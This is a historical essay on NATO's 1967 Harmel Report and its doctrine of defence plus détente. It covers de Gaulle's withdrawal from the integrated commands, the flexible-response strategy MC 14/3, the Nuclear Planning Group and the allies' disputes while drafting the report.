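# The 1967 Harmel Report and NATO's doctrine of defence plus détente

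## Why did NATO need a new purpose in 1966?

*The Future Tasks of the Alliance*, better known as the Harmel Report, is a seventeen-paragraph policy statement that the fifteen governments of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) adopted in Brussels in December 1967. The governments took on two tasks. The first was to keep enough military strength and political solidarity to deter an attack and defend against one. The second was to seek, with that security in place, a more stable relationship with the Soviet Union in which the two sides could solve the political disputes dividing Europe.

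The Harmel Report is named after Pierre Harmel, the Belgian foreign minister, who asked for a study of the alliance's future in 1966. France had just pulled its forces out of NATO's commands, Britain was threatening to bring troops home from Germany, and the United States was becoming more deeply involved in the Vietnam War. The fear of a Soviet attack, which had brought the members together, had faded in much of Western Europe.

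### An alliance that runs on consent

The United States, Canada and ten Western European states founded NATO in April 1949. Each promised to treat an armed attack on one member as an attack on all. Greece and Turkey joined in 1952 and West Germany in 1955, the year the Soviet Union formed its own alliance, the Warsaw Pact.

NATO's founders left most of its institutions to be built later. In *The divide*, a study of French and German attitudes to NATO, Rynning (2017) traces these institutions to two short articles of the treaty. Article 4 lets any member that feels threatened call for consultations, and Article 9 sets up a Council on which every member sits. At first the Council consisted of foreign ministers who met occasionally. At Lisbon in 1952 the allies made it the North Atlantic Council, which has been in permanent session since. Each government keeps an ambassador there, a secretary-general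 and an international staff support them, and ministers attend the larger meetings. Between April 1952 and July 1954 the Council met 185 times.

Every Council decision needs the consent of every member, so Luxembourg can in principle block the United States. In a secret study of its own habits of consultation, NATO (1963) described itself as a voluntary organisation of sovereign states. It concluded that a few members might therefore act in ways the rest could not support, or that one member's opposition might keep the whole alliance from acting. A few years earlier, the Belgian ambassador had asked whether a government could support the alliance and still keep its freedom of action.

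NATO has a military organisation alongside the Council. In peacetime, members assign forces to "integrated" commands, which are international headquarters that would direct those forces in a war. An American general holds the top post in Europe. A country can belong to the treaty without belonging to these commands, though few people had reason to care about this distinction before 1966.

### Deterrence, détente and the German question

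Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. In the 1950s NATO relied on "massive retaliation", the threat to answer a Soviet attack with an all-out nuclear strike. This threat was hard to believe in a small crisis, because Washington seemed unlikely to start a nuclear war over something like a blocked road to Berlin. By the mid-1960s the Americans wanted a strategy of "flexible response", meeting an attack at a suitable level, conventional or nuclear, and escalating only as needed. The allies adopted it in the same month as the Harmel Report.

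Détente, from the French for slackening, is a deliberate easing of tension between adversaries through trade, visits, regular talks or arms agreements. It is less than a peace settlement, because two governments can get on much better and still disagree about everything that divided them.

In Europe the largest of those disagreements was the German question. The victors of 1945 had occupied Germany in four zones, and since 1949 there had been two German states, one in each camp. No peace treaty had fixed the country's borders, and West Berlin, with its American, British and French garrisons, lay deep inside East Germany. The official Western aim was reunification. Hansard (1966), the British parliamentary record, records the prime minister, Harold Wilson, telling the Commons in May 1966 that he still sought this through self-determination and a peace treaty with a freely elected all-German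 government. The Western aim was clearer than the means of achieving it. When the West German chancellor, Ludwig Erhard, pressed his allies in 1964 to put a reunification plan to Moscow, the US secretary of state, Dean Rusk, complained that it "did not have enough meat in it", according to the State Department's Office of the Historian in its volume on Germany.

An underlying question was whether German reunification or détente should come first. Détente might never start if it had to wait for reunification, but West Germans had reason to worry that everyone would get used to a divided Germany if détente came first.

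By 1966 a détente of sorts was under way. The Soviet Union and the West had come close to war over Berlin between 1958 and 1961 and over Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962. Tensions then eased, and at Christmas 1963 an agreement let families visit one another across the Berlin Wall. The historian Lawrence S. Kaplan emphasises two Soviet retreats: the removal of the missiles from Cuba, and a 1964 treaty with East Germany that left out the status of West Berlin. According to Kaplan, many Europeans came to assume that the Soviet bloc was moving towards normal, if often hostile, relations with NATO.

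This was good news for Europe, but it made a military alliance harder to justify. *The Significance of NATO* (Hughes, 1965), a secret memorandum to Rusk from the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, reported that West Europeans no longer much feared a direct attack. In strictly military terms, Hughes wrote, the United States could probably deter one for the next several years even if NATO disappeared. He saw NATO's uses as largely political. It tied West Germany to its neighbours without frightening them, kept the Americans in Europe, and gave countries with anti-military traditions, such as Denmark, an acceptable reason to have armed forces. Yet its governments still had to justify it by pointing to a Soviet menace that their citizens felt less and less. Hughes openly wanted to preserve NATO as an instrument of American influence, so his account of what Europeans wanted calls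 for some care. His description of the gap between the alliance's official reason and its actual uses is harder to dismiss, since it did not help his own side.

### De Gaulle's letter

Hughes also predicted a French challenge before 1969, and it came within seven months. On 7 March 1966 de Gaulle told Lyndon Johnson, in *Letter From President de Gaulle to President Johnson*, that France would remain in the treaty and fight beside any ally that suffered unprovoked aggression. But he proposed to recover full sovereignty over French territory, "to terminate her participation in 'integrated' commands" and to stop placing French forces at NATO's disposal. Foreign troops and bases in France would have to come under French command or leave. He wrote that he wanted to modify the form of the alliance without altering its basis.

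The Office of the Historian, in its survey of Johnson's policy towards Western Europe, calls de Gaulle's motives elusive. It reports that many observers believed he thought the Soviet threat had shrunk enough for France to go its own way. In June he travelled to Moscow. The Bundesarchiv's *Dokumente zur Deutschlandpolitik* (1981), a West German collection of documents on the German question, lists the trip right after France's exit among the main events of 1966. Together the two events suggested that an ally could have American protection under the treaty, leave the military organisation and pursue its own détente. Nothing stopped other allies from trying the same. American officials worried most about West Germany, which they feared might seek its own solution to reunification.

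Johnson avoided a quarrel with France. He replied the same evening that the French course raised "grave questions" about the balance between the alliance's responsibilities and its benefits, and then began rebuilding NATO without French forces. In remarks on 23 March, which The American Presidency Project reprints, he argued that even the mightiest arsenal would not deter an aggressor who knew that his victims were too divided to decide. By this argument, deterrence depended partly on political unity, so a quarrel over command arrangements could look like a security problem.

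The other fourteen members stayed united. They moved the headquarters to Belgium and took their defence business to a Defence Planning Committee without France. The communiqué of the December 1966 ministerial meeting devotes seven paragraphs to nuclear planning, strategy and forces, then notes that France took no part in those discussions or decisions (NATO, 1966). France kept its seat on the Council, however, so any declaration by all fifteen members still needed de Gaulle's consent.

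### Troops, Vietnam and the year 1969

Disputes over money were also straining the alliance. Britain and the United States kept large forces in West Germany, and their upkeep drained pounds and dollars abroad. Both governments wanted West Germany to offset the loss with payments and purchases. In the summer of 1966 the British, short of funds, said they would cut their force unless the Germans paid. Chancellor Erhard flew to Washington in late September hoping for relief on the American bill, but he didn't get it. His government fell in October. A grand coalition of the two largest parties took over, with Kurt Georg Kiesinger as chancellor and Willy Brandt, who was keener on contacts with the East, as foreign minister. The three governments did not settle the troop costs until April 1967, after the American negotiator, John McCloy, had persuaded the British to put off any withdrawal for six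 months.

Vietnam made this worse. According to Kaplan, the allies at first accepted the American case for the war but turned against it after the large deployments of 1965. They objected partly to the harm to civilians, but largely because they believed the United States was sending Asia troops and resources it owed to Europe. Guderzo, in *Johnson and the Atlantic Alliance in 1967*, describes Rusk assuring Brandt in February 1967, probably without convincing him, that the president spent far more time on Europe than on the "relatively straight-forward problem" in Vietnam.

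Another, older complaint was that Washington decided first and told its allies later. Hughes conceded that the Council learned of many American moves only after the event or through the press. Vice President Hubert Humphrey made a similar point publicly in an April 1967 speech (now in the Minnesota Historical Society's collections), saying that Americans had all too often seen the West Europeans as "compliant junior partners".

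Under Article 13 of the North Atlantic Treaty, any member may leave once the treaty has been in force for twenty years, by giving the US government one year's notice. The treaty took effect in August 1949, so this right would begin in August 1969. The treaty has no final date and needed no renewal, and if one member leaves, the others remain bound to one another. Many people nevertheless mistook 1969 for an expiry date. The Spectator's *Forward to Sedan* (1966), an article on de Gaulle's letters, described the treaty as coming "up for renewal" in 1969, and the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, still wrote of a "potential expiration date" decades later. NATO's *Harmel Report*, a history on the alliance's website, calls the fears for 1969 "unjustified".

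The date still mattered because from 1969 a government could leave NATO, and so might have to defend its membership at home. De Gaulle had promised to keep France in the alliance unless East-West relations changed fundamentally before then.

Kaplan thinks the pressures on NATO might have led to its dissolution. Hughes, writing before the French withdrawal, held that every member except France wanted the alliance to continue and that its strains alone would not break it up. The conduct of the other fourteen members in 1966 fits Hughes's view better. The more likely danger was that the allies would stay in NATO but drift, each making its own arrangements with Moscow, while voters saw less and less point in paying for army divisions on the Elbe.

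### What the Three Wise Men had already tried

The allies had tried to improve consultation ten years earlier. In May 1956 the Council asked three foreign ministers, Lester Pearson of Canada, Gaetano Martino of Italy and Halvard Lange of Norway, how members might cooperate better outside military affairs. According to Rynning, the "Three Wise Men" proposed five rules. Members should inform the Council of anything that significantly affects the alliance. Any member may raise a matter of common interest. Governments should consult before they adopt a policy that significantly affects the others. They should take account of the others' views even when there is no consensus. When there is a consensus, national policy should reflect it, and a government that cannot comply should explain why to the Council.

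Before the Committee of Three could report, two of NATO's largest members broke nearly every rule for consultation it was about to recommend. At the end of October 1956, Britain and France attacked Egypt, in concert with Israel, to regain control of the Suez Canal. They had not told the United States, which then forced them to stop. The report came out in December and drew little attention. Suez had shown that the report was right about the need for consultation, but also how little the smaller allies counted when the larger ones wanted to act quickly. The Council endorsed the report, but Kaplan judges that governments largely ignored its advice on early consultation for the next decade.

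NATO's secret 1963 study reached a similar conclusion. It found that the allies had worked out the principles of consultation almost at the start and had mostly repeated them since. Nobody had ever defined the "common interest" that was supposed to qualify a subject for discussion in the Council, and the six members of the Common Market rarely discussed their own political and military plans there. The deciding factor was "the will of governments to consult". Rynning instead attributes the problem to disagreement over what consultation was for. Some allies wanted an Atlantic community that would constrain national foreign policies, while others, France above all, wanted military tools from NATO and freedom to act as they chose otherwise. The two explanations are compatible, and both imply that a sixth rule for consultation would not have helped.

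### Johnson's speech and Harmel's proposal

In the autumn of 1966 the United States, NATO's largest member, changed its public position on East-West relations. In a speech to the National Conference of Editorial Writers in New York on 7 October, President Johnson called for a move from coexistence with the East to "peaceful engagement". His proposals included looser export controls on hundreds of non-strategic goods. More importantly, he no longer treated progress on Germany as a condition for better East-West relations. He expected relations to improve first, and Germany to reunite in time within a Europe that was already becoming less divided.

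Johnson had spoken of building bridges to Eastern Europe since 1964, and the steps he announced in this speech were modest. But he also used it to call for a modernised NATO. An ally that wanted to talk to Moscow could now say it was following American policy, without having to follow de Gaulle's example.

Harmel made his proposal the following month and put it to the Council when ministers met in Paris in mid-December. NATO's *Harmel Report*, the archive's history of the exercise, describes the proposal as a joint analysis of how the events of the previous twenty years had affected the alliance's aims and methods, and whether its members needed to consult better. The obituary *In memoriam Pierre Harmel* (2009) says he wanted to reflect without preconceptions and spoke of a "new bible" for NATO. Since 1959 Article 12 had allowed any member to call for a review of the treaty itself, but Harmel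 asked only for a study, which bound nobody in advance. That probably made it easier for France to let the proposal through.

The ministers, including the French, approved the proposal. In their communiqué, they credited it to Belgium, recalled a Canadian initiative of December 1964, and resolved to identify the tasks before the alliance so as to strengthen it "as a factor for a durable peace". The communiqué already contained half of the doctrine that the Harmel Report would set out a year later, the claim that defence had made détente possible. In its third paragraph, the ministers attributed the "present marked reduction of tension in Europe" to NATO's deterrent strength and solidarity. In the sixth, they welcomed a report on East-West relations that they had ordered in June. The allies had yet to agree that seeking détente was itself part of NATO's job.

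NATO's members gave themselves a year to see whether they could find a new purpose for the alliance. Hansard (1967) records the timetable that a British minister, George Thomson, brought back from a Council meeting on 15 February 1967, with an interim report due to ministers in June and a final one in December.

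## What does the Harmel Report say?

The allies' ministers approved the Harmel Report on schedule, on 14 December 1967, at the end of their first meeting in the new Brussels headquarters, and published it as an annex to their communiqué. Manlio Brosio, NATO's secretary-general, said soon afterwards that there was "nothing spectacular in it, nothing unforeseen". Rynning, who quotes him, finds the report more remarkable, arguing that the allies made NATO the focal point for any change in Europe's security order by giving it a political role alongside its military one.

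The report has fewer than 1,500 words. It drew on four studies of East-West relations, relations among the allies, defence policy and relations with other countries, all of which the governments kept secret. Hansard (1968) records that in June 1968 an MP asked whether Britain would propose publishing the studies, and the minister, Fred Mulley, refused because they were confidential NATO documents.

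The first four paragraphs are mostly preliminaries. In paragraph 3 the ministers concluded that they could handle NATO's future tasks within the existing treaty, using methods that "have proved their value over many years". This was a generous assessment, because consultation had worked poorly since 1956. Paragraph 4 lists what had changed since 1949. Western Europe had recovered, the Soviet Union had become a superpower, and the Communist world was "no longer monolithic". The Soviet doctrine of "peaceful co-existence", which held that the two systems could compete without war, had changed the nature of the confrontation "but not the basic problems".

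### Two functions and the order between them

Paragraph 5 sets out the doctrine. NATO's first function is to deter aggression "and other forms of pressure", and to defend its members if deterrence fails. Its second is to search for a more stable relationship in which the two sides can solve their political disputes.

The Harmel Report argues that a crisis is always possible because the central political issues in Europe, above all the German question, remain unsolved. The allies will therefore keep enough forces to preserve a military balance. This balance creates "a climate of stability, security and confidence", in which they can work on the disputes that made the forces necessary. The report calls military security and détente "not contradictory but complementary", and collective defence "the necessary condition" for an effective policy of détente.

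Rynning reads this as privileging defence, and he is right that détente depends on defence and not the reverse. No ally could cite paragraph 5 to justify giving up its defences for the sake of détente. But the ministers treated strong forces as necessary and did not suggest that they would settle anything by themselves. They saw the way to peace as using the alliance "constructively in the interest of détente". Although defence comes first, the allies could pursue both tasks at once. A year earlier the ministers had already credited NATO's strength with reducing tension in Europe, so by their own account the right climate existed.

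The Harmel Report asserts that collective defence stabilises world politics but gives no evidence. A critic could reply that one side's forces alarm the other and so prolong the tension. The report's only concession to this worry is its interest in cutting forces on both sides together.

The Harmel Report says that any settlement in Europe must involve both the Soviet Union and the United States. This ruled out a settlement made by Europeans alone, an idea that had some appeal in Paris.

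### Free to differ, but expected to consult

Paragraph 7 says that the allies remain sovereign and need not "subordinate their policies to collective decision". It describes NATO as a "forum and clearing house" where each government can learn what the others want before deciding its own policy.

The Three Wise Men had wanted national policy to follow any consensus in the Council. In 1967 the ministers asked only for "frank and timely consultations" and said the allies would do better if they stayed on "parallel courses". Since governments had mostly ignored the stricter advice, the weaker wording probably made little difference. Rynning calls it a pragmatic statement that offered no vision of an Atlantic community.

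Paragraph 7 also says that each ally "should play its full part" in improving relations with the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, so a foreign minister who flew to Warsaw or Moscow could now claim to be doing NATO's work. But the pursuit of détente "must not be allowed to split the Alliance". The ministers did not say who would decide when an ally had broken this rule, or what would follow.

### Germany and the European order

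Paragraphs 8 to 12 concern the political settlement that détente was meant to produce. The ministers answered the old question of whether détente or German reunification should come first by treating them as earlier and later stages of one process. Détente could begin at once, through "realistic measures", but it was "not the final goal", and no "final and stable settlement" was possible without a solution to the German question. NATO's ultimate political purpose was "a just and lasting peaceful order in Europe" with suitable security guarantees.

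The communiqué to which the report was annexed is more specific. It refers to the German people's "fundamental right to re-unification", a phrase missing from the report itself. Some West Germans feared that détente would end hopes of reunification, and NATO thus assured them that it remained a goal, but set no date. The ministers accepted that an early solution was unlikely and agreed that the only realistic way forward was the West German government's step-by-step approach, which included better relations with Eastern Europe.

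Paragraph 10 notes that most contacts with the East were between pairs of countries, though some subjects needed wider talks. Paragraph 11 preserves the special responsibilities for Germany that the United States, Britain and France had held since 1945. These three powers would continue to discuss reunification with Moscow after agreeing a position with West Germany. The other eleven allies were promised only "timely discussions" of Western policy.

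In paragraph 12 the allies undertook to review policies for overcoming the division of Germany, as part of an "active and constant preparation for the time when" useful talks might be possible. They made no proposal to Moscow, and negotiations might be years away, but the preparation was useful because fifteen governments could not agree on a joint position quickly.

### Force cuts, exposed flanks and unfinished business

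The Harmel Report says in paragraph 5 that instability "still precludes" a balanced reduction of forces, meaning cuts by both alliances. In paragraph 13, the ministers nevertheless promise to intensify their studies of such reductions, as a sign of their will to reach an effective détente.

Paragraph 14 discusses the "exposed areas", especially the south-eastern flank. Greece and Turkey, the two allies there, had just been through a crisis over Cyprus, which the communiqué mentions but the Harmel Report does not. The ministers left the continuing crisis in the Middle East to the United Nations.

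Paragraph 15 acknowledges that conflicts outside the treaty area could damage its security. The allies, "or such of them as wish to do so", would continue to discuss these conflicts "without commitment". The report does not name Vietnam, though it was the one that most divided them.

The last two paragraphs assign further work. Paragraph 16 instructs the permanent Council to carry out the follow-up "in the years ahead", either by speeding up existing work or by bringing in experts from the capitals. In paragraph 17 the ministers admitted that they had not fully examined some important problems and had not yet reached others. They told their ambassadors to start on these "without delay" and report back. The original study was a one-year exercise, but neither paragraph sets an end date for the follow-up.

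### What the allies left out

Paragraph 5 never identifies the potential aggressor, and the word "nuclear" does not appear anywhere in the report. Four larger omissions matter for how the doctrine worked later:

- There is no agreed finding on Soviet intentions. In paragraph 8 the ministers saw "ground for hope" that the Eastern governments "may eventually" come to see advantages in a settlement. An optimist and a sceptic could both sign that.
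- There is no test of Soviet conduct. The ministers did not list anything Moscow had to do before détente could proceed, or anything that would oblige the allies to stop.
- There is no rule for shifting effort between the two functions. The allies promised "a suitable military capability" and left its size open, so the report could not tell a finance minister whether to spend more on defence in a bad year or less in a good one.
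- There is no penalty for an ally that goes its own way, even if the others think it is splitting the alliance.

The Harmel Report is loosely drafted for an agreement, but its gaps were useful to governments that disagreed about Moscow, because each could fill them with its own beliefs. The allies could be somewhat vague about defence in particular because fourteen of them adopted a much more detailed document on it in the same week.

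### Flexible response

That document was MC 14/3, the Military Committee's overall strategy for defending the NATO area. It replaced MC 14/2 of 1957, usually remembered as the strategy of massive retaliation. Pedlow's official history, *NATO Strategy Documents 1949-1969*, shows that the older strategy was less rigid than its reputation. It allowed NATO to meet infiltration, border raids and local hostile actions with conventional forces alone. But if the Soviet Union tried to widen or prolong such an action, NATO would use everything it had, since "in no case" was there a concept of limited war with the Soviets. The Dutch ambassador found this too categorical even in 1957.

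The threat lost credibility as Soviet missiles became able to reach American cities. De Gaulle expressed the European doubt when he said, "No U.S. President will exchange Chicago for Lyon." In 1963 NATO's planners drafted a more flexible strategy to address this problem, but de Gaulle's own government would not accept it, several other allies were uneasy, and work stopped that autumn. The French withdrawal of 1966 removed the main opponent, and by September 1967 the chiefs of staff of the other fourteen members had approved a new text.

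In the final version, NATO (1968) set out three kinds of response to an attack:

- Direct defence means defeating the attack at the level the enemy has chosen, so that the enemy has to give up or take the risk of escalating. It could include nuclear weapons if the political authorities had authorised them.
- Deliberate escalation means raising the intensity of the fighting in steps, under control where possible, until the attack no longer seems worth the danger. NATO might open another front, act at sea, use a nuclear weapon as a demonstration, or strike selected military targets with nuclear weapons.
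- General nuclear response means massive strikes on the enemy's nuclear forces, other military targets and, as required, cities and industry.

NATO would meet anything short of a major nuclear attack with direct defence first and escalate if that failed. The planners deliberately left open when NATO would use nuclear weapons first. They reasoned that an attacker who could not predict the response would have to assume that any attack carried an unacceptable risk. Pedlow sees escalation as the real novelty, since earlier strategies had already contained some flexibility. He reports that the historian Beatrice Heuser prefers the name "flexible escalation".

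The vagueness of MC 14/3 confused the enemy. It also made the strategy acceptable both to allies that wanted the nuclear threat to come early and to those that hoped for a long conventional defence. Pedlow credits this flexibility of interpretation with keeping the strategy in force until the end of 1991, far longer than any before it.

### The threat assessment behind the strategy

The Defence Planning Committee had given the military authorities guidance on 9 May 1967. NATO's *Final Communiqué* (1967) said little more than that ministers had provided "political, strategic, and economic guidance". The guidance contains the view of the Soviet Union that the Harmel Report lacks.

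NATO (1967) told its commanders that the Soviet leaders had not renounced the spread of Communist influence throughout the world as an ultimate aim, but that in Europe they appeared to have followed "a more cautious line" in recent years. Elsewhere they exploited every opportunity they could take without military risk. NATO considered a deliberate general war unlikely as long as the alliance could inflict catastrophic damage on Soviet society even after a surprise attack. It also considered a limited war unlikely, provided Moscow still saw the danger of nuclear escalation. The ministers would not rule out an attack, because Moscow might come to doubt the allies' cohesion, determination or ability to resist. War might also start by accident or miscalculation.

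The ministers also hedged on warning time. The Warsaw Pact could mount a large surprise attack, so NATO had to plan for one. If the Pact instead took time to build up its forces, estimates of the military warning ranged from 4 to 15 days for an attack by 80 divisions on the central front. Given the political climate of 1967, the ministers thought weeks or even months of rising tension would probably come first. They considered it too risky to base all their force planning on this, but they wanted plans for sending reinforcements during such a period.

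The fourteen did have an agreed assessment, but it was secret. It attributed Soviet caution partly to "political changes in the world" and partly to the Western deterrent, but did not specify how much each contributed. The advice to the generals was the same whether Moscow had given up on expansion or was only waiting for an opportunity.

The generals' version, MC 14/3, was more pessimistic. It added that the Soviets would seek a clear military advantage "by every possible means" and might adopt more aggressive policies if they got one. It also described a limited attack in which Moscow would seize something quickly and then call for negotiations to keep it. When the ministers adopted MC 14/3 in December, they noted that its wording and emphasis differed in places from their guidance, and that the guidance must prevail in any dispute over meaning.

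### The Nuclear Planning Group

A strategy that might involve nuclear explosions on West German soil raised the question of who would plan them. In the early 1960s the allies had argued about sharing ownership and control of nuclear forces. In May 1965 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, proposed giving them a larger part in planning and consultation instead. In December 1966 the allies created two permanent bodies. The Nuclear Defence Affairs Committee was open to every ally, and a Nuclear Planning Group of seven defence ministers would do the detailed work under it.

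NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group* (2017), a collection of documents from its archives, lists the group's first members as Canada, Italy, the Netherlands, Turkey, West Germany, Britain and the United States. Greece was to take over Turkey's seat for part of the term, which ran to June 1968. At the first meeting, in Washington on 6 and 7 April 1967, McNamara led the discussion of long-range nuclear forces and missile defence, and his British counterpart, Denis Healey, led the discussion of shorter-range weapons. The Turkish minister raised nuclear demolition charges, and Gerhard Schröder of West Germany spoke about the role of countries with nuclear weapons on their territory.

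According to the communiqué, reprinted in Hansard (1967), the group let governments "exert a direct influence on nuclear planning", which is much less than a veto over the use of nuclear weapons. MC 14/3 promised prior consultation in the Council only for smaller kinds of attack, where conventional forces were failing but general war had not begun. The planners expected to have time to consult in a full-scale conventional attack, but wrote that the possibilities for consultation after a nuclear attack would be "extremely limited".

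McNamara also told the seven ministers about American talks with Moscow on slowing the arms race, and they noted a US promise to keep the allies fully informed. West Germany and Italy could therefore discuss both the weapons and the negotiations about them at the same meeting.

### How the public and secret texts supported each other

Pedlow shows that ministers approved MC 48/3, the companion paper on carrying out the new strategy, in 1969, although NATO's web history of the Harmel Report lists it among the documents of 1967. The cover page of NATO's *Décision finale sur le MC 14/3* (1968), the official French version, confirms that ministers adopted MC 14/3 on 12 December 1967. That document is often dated January 1968, when NATO issued the final text.

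| Date | Who acted | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 14 December 1966 | Defence Planning Committee, without France | Created the two nuclear planning bodies |
| 9 May 1967 | Defence Planning Committee, without France | Gave guidance to the military authorities |
| 16 September 1967 | Chiefs of staff, in Oslo | Approved MC 14/3 |
| 12 December 1967 | Defence Planning Committee, without France | Adopted MC 14/3 |
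| 14 December 1967 | North Atlantic Council, all fifteen members | Approved the Harmel Report |
| 4 December 1969 | Defence Planning Committee, without France | Approved MC 48/3 |

Two days therefore separated the secret strategy from the public doctrine. The Harmel Report did not explain how NATO meant to fight, so NATO's web history exaggerates when it describes the report as having communicated the spirit of the classified strategy to the public. Ministers described the strategy publicly in the communiqué, where they announced "a flexible and balanced range of appropriate responses, conventional and nuclear". The web history is more convincing when it adds that the report's language on defence gave governments a chance to win support for the new strategy.

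They needed that support because flexible response depended on expensive, ready conventional forces. In their May guidance the ministers expected defence to take no larger a share of national income up to 1975 than in 1965, and possibly a smaller one. They judged the existing conventional forces in Central Europe acceptable, provided the allies improved them. Direct defence would have become impossible if one government after another had brought troops home in response to détente. The Harmel Report gave ministers a public answer to voters who asked why the army was still there when tension had eased. They could say that the army had helped to ease it and that both sides should cut their forces together.

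MC 14/3 supported the Harmel Report by giving its phrase "a suitable military capability" a definite meaning. MC 14/3 also made deterrence depend on Moscow's belief in NATO's "determination, military strength and political cohesion". The Harmel Report, as a declaration by all fifteen governments, was some evidence of that cohesion. France had no part in the strategy, but it signed the report, which called collective defence a necessary condition of détente.

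## What did the allies disagree about, and how did they reach a common text?

France signed the Harmel Report after opposing almost every draft of it. On 25 October 1967, seven weeks before ministers approved the final version, the French ambassador to NATO, Roger Seydoux, called the current summary "absolutely unacceptable even as a point of departure for discussion". The CIA's *The Harmel Study* (1967), a secret memorandum finished on 7 December, gives the fullest account of these disputes. It relies partly on diplomats who had lost patience with France, so it is more reliable on what the French did than on why.

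Some allies were much more willing than others to believe that Moscow wanted peace in Europe. The allies also disagreed about whether NATO should have a common policy towards the East or leave détente to each government, and this dispute delayed the drafting far more.

### What did Moscow want?

The allies had a shared description of Soviet conduct to work from. NATO's *Report by the Expert Working Group* (1967) described the Soviet leadership as stable, preoccupied with the economy, at times close to a rupture with China, and above all cautious. It left the reasons for that caution open to argument.

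After the allied ministers met in Luxembourg on 13 and 14 June 1967, Harlan Cleveland, the American ambassador to NATO, ranked their governments by how hopeful they were about détente. His cable, the State Department's *Telegram From the Mission to the North Atlantic Treaty Organization*, lists the Scandinavians, Canadians and British as the more hopeful and the West Germans, Dutch and Greeks as the more sceptical. He thought everyone had become more pessimistic, partly because of the Soviet role in that month's Arab-Israeli war. Ministers who spoke hopefully of détente now took care to add that NATO must keep its deterrent. This was one diplomat's impression, but his superiors in Washington replied that theirs was much the same, and NATO's web history also contrasts British optimism with West German scepticism.

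France does not fit easily into Cleveland's range, because de Gaulle believed that the Soviet threat had diminished but that the alliance was still necessary. According to Bagnato's *NATO in the mid-1960s*, which is based on Manlio Brosio's diaries, de Gaulle told Brosio, the new secretary-general, in September 1964 that NATO needed enough forces to fight if the Warsaw Pact attacked. He also said that American attention had moved to the Pacific and that the United States would not come to Europe's aid. His remedy was for France to deal with the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe as a nation rather than as a member of a bloc, and for both alliances to matter less over time.

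The French concluded that NATO should have nothing to do with détente. Their foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, told Brosio that NATO was a military and defensive alliance and that "the quieter we stay, the better". In Luxembourg the French applied this principle to the Middle East as well. The other ministers wanted the communiqué to say that all the allies sought good relations with every country in the region. The French delegate had orders to block the sentence, even if the meeting then ended without a communiqué. Cleveland told the State Department that Paris was courting Arab governments and did not want its efforts associated with those of Britain and the United States. Several Arab governments had just broken relations with those two countries. After an hour and a half, the Italian foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, resolved the dispute by proposing to drop the sentence.

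The West Germans distrusted Moscow more than most, but they disagreed among themselves about what to do. Since 1955 Bonn had followed the Hallstein doctrine, refusing to open diplomatic relations with countries that recognised East Germany. Soviet-bloc governments kept demanding that Bonn recognise East Germany as a condition of détente, and Rynning argues that this made West Germany look like the obstacle to progress. The grand coalition began to relax the doctrine and established relations with Romania in January 1967. Chancellor Kiesinger still wanted NATO to stand firm until a new European order was in sight.

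His foreign minister, Brandt, told the Luxembourg meeting that Bonn would keep pursuing gradual rapprochement with the East and called on NATO to attend to the "management of detente". He also asked the Council to oppose discrimination among allies in détente, presumably because he worried that Moscow would be friendly to Paris and hostile to Bonn. The French objected to this request too, and the ministers settled for saying that détente should benefit every member of the alliance.

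Britain, Canada, Denmark and Norway all wanted NATO to work out moves towards a settlement with the Soviet Union. The British had reason to press this carefully, because they were applying to join the Common Market and France could block their entry. The Danes and Norwegians later complained that an American draft on defence gave too little weight to the prospects for détente. The Dutch were sceptical about Soviet motives but were among the governments most determined to finish the study. Cleveland did not place Turkey on his scale, and recorded only that the Turks, like the Greeks, were anxious for the allies to support a continuing United Nations presence in Cyprus.

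American officials took a middle position. In a paper for the December 1966 meeting, quoted by Bagnato, the State Department held that war in Europe had become less likely but that the nature of the Soviet threat still called for an effective NATO. It also treated a strong alliance as a precondition for genuine détente. Cleveland hoped the allies could stay one step ahead of the Soviets in moving toward a settlement "without getting sentimental about it". The German scholar Helga Haftendorn points out that Johnson and de Gaulle had both called for détente in 1966 with very different objectives, so agreeing on the word did little to resolve the allies' differences.

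A government's view of Soviet motives did not reliably indicate what it wanted from NATO. De Gaulle was relaxed about the Soviet threat but wanted NATO to keep out of détente, while Brandt wanted NATO to help manage détente even though he represented West Germany, one of the allies most suspicious of the Soviet Union.

### Détente as a means and as an end

Rynning's distinction between détente as a means and détente as an end explains some of the disagreement. Governments can treat détente as a series of small steps that reduce tension and slowly change the relationship, perhaps until a settlement becomes possible, or as a condition that both sides reach only after a full settlement.

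Bonn's new relations with Romania show how these views of détente differed. Someone who saw détente as a means would welcome an embassy in Bucharest, because trade and regular contact might change how Romania dealt with West Germany, while someone who saw it as an end would worry that Bonn had made a concession. The Soviet bloc wanted West Germany to accept that there were two German states, and each step towards doing so left Bonn with less to offer in exchange for reunification.

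Johnson's policy was gradualist, while Kiesinger's came much closer to treating détente as an end in itself. They clashed over the idea of a general East-West conference on European security. Most allies thought they should accept the prospect of one, if only to counter Soviet propaganda, but they knew Moscow might use it to promote a unified but neutral Germany, which would take West Germany out of NATO. According to Rynning, the West Germans resisted until the very end of the exercise and then agreed reluctantly.

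Rynning concludes that the governments that wanted to stand firm prevailed in the Harmel Report, because it put defence before détente. This seems to conflate two possible conditions for détente. The allies required defence, but they did not require a German settlement before détente could begin. In its final paper, which Rynning quotes in a footnote, the East-West study group welcomed "mutually beneficial minor arrangements" while giving priority to deeper cooperation that would lead to a durable settlement. The allies thus combined the small steps proposed by the gradualists with Bonn's ultimate goal.

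### The sceptic in the chair

Brosio, who had to bring these governments together, thought the project was a mistake. He called himself an honest broker in public, but according to Bagnato, he called Harmel's proposal "crackbrained" in his diary. He thought a study of whether NATO was still needed would encourage people to believe it was not. When the Belgian ambassador, André de Staercke, told him the allies had to find a mission for NATO, Brosio wrote, "As if it needed to be found."

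Brosio feared that détente would break up the alliance from within, and he considered American policy even more dangerous than French policy. The United States was negotiating with the Soviet Union on a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which would bar West Germany from having them. Brosio believed that Moscow wanted the treaty to weaken Germany, and that Washington would make concessions in Europe in return for Soviet help in Vietnam. He thought the West Germans would then feel abandoned and might seek their own agreement with Moscow. In November 1966 he told an American official that an "indiscriminate policy of détente" was incompatible with West Germany staying in the alliance.

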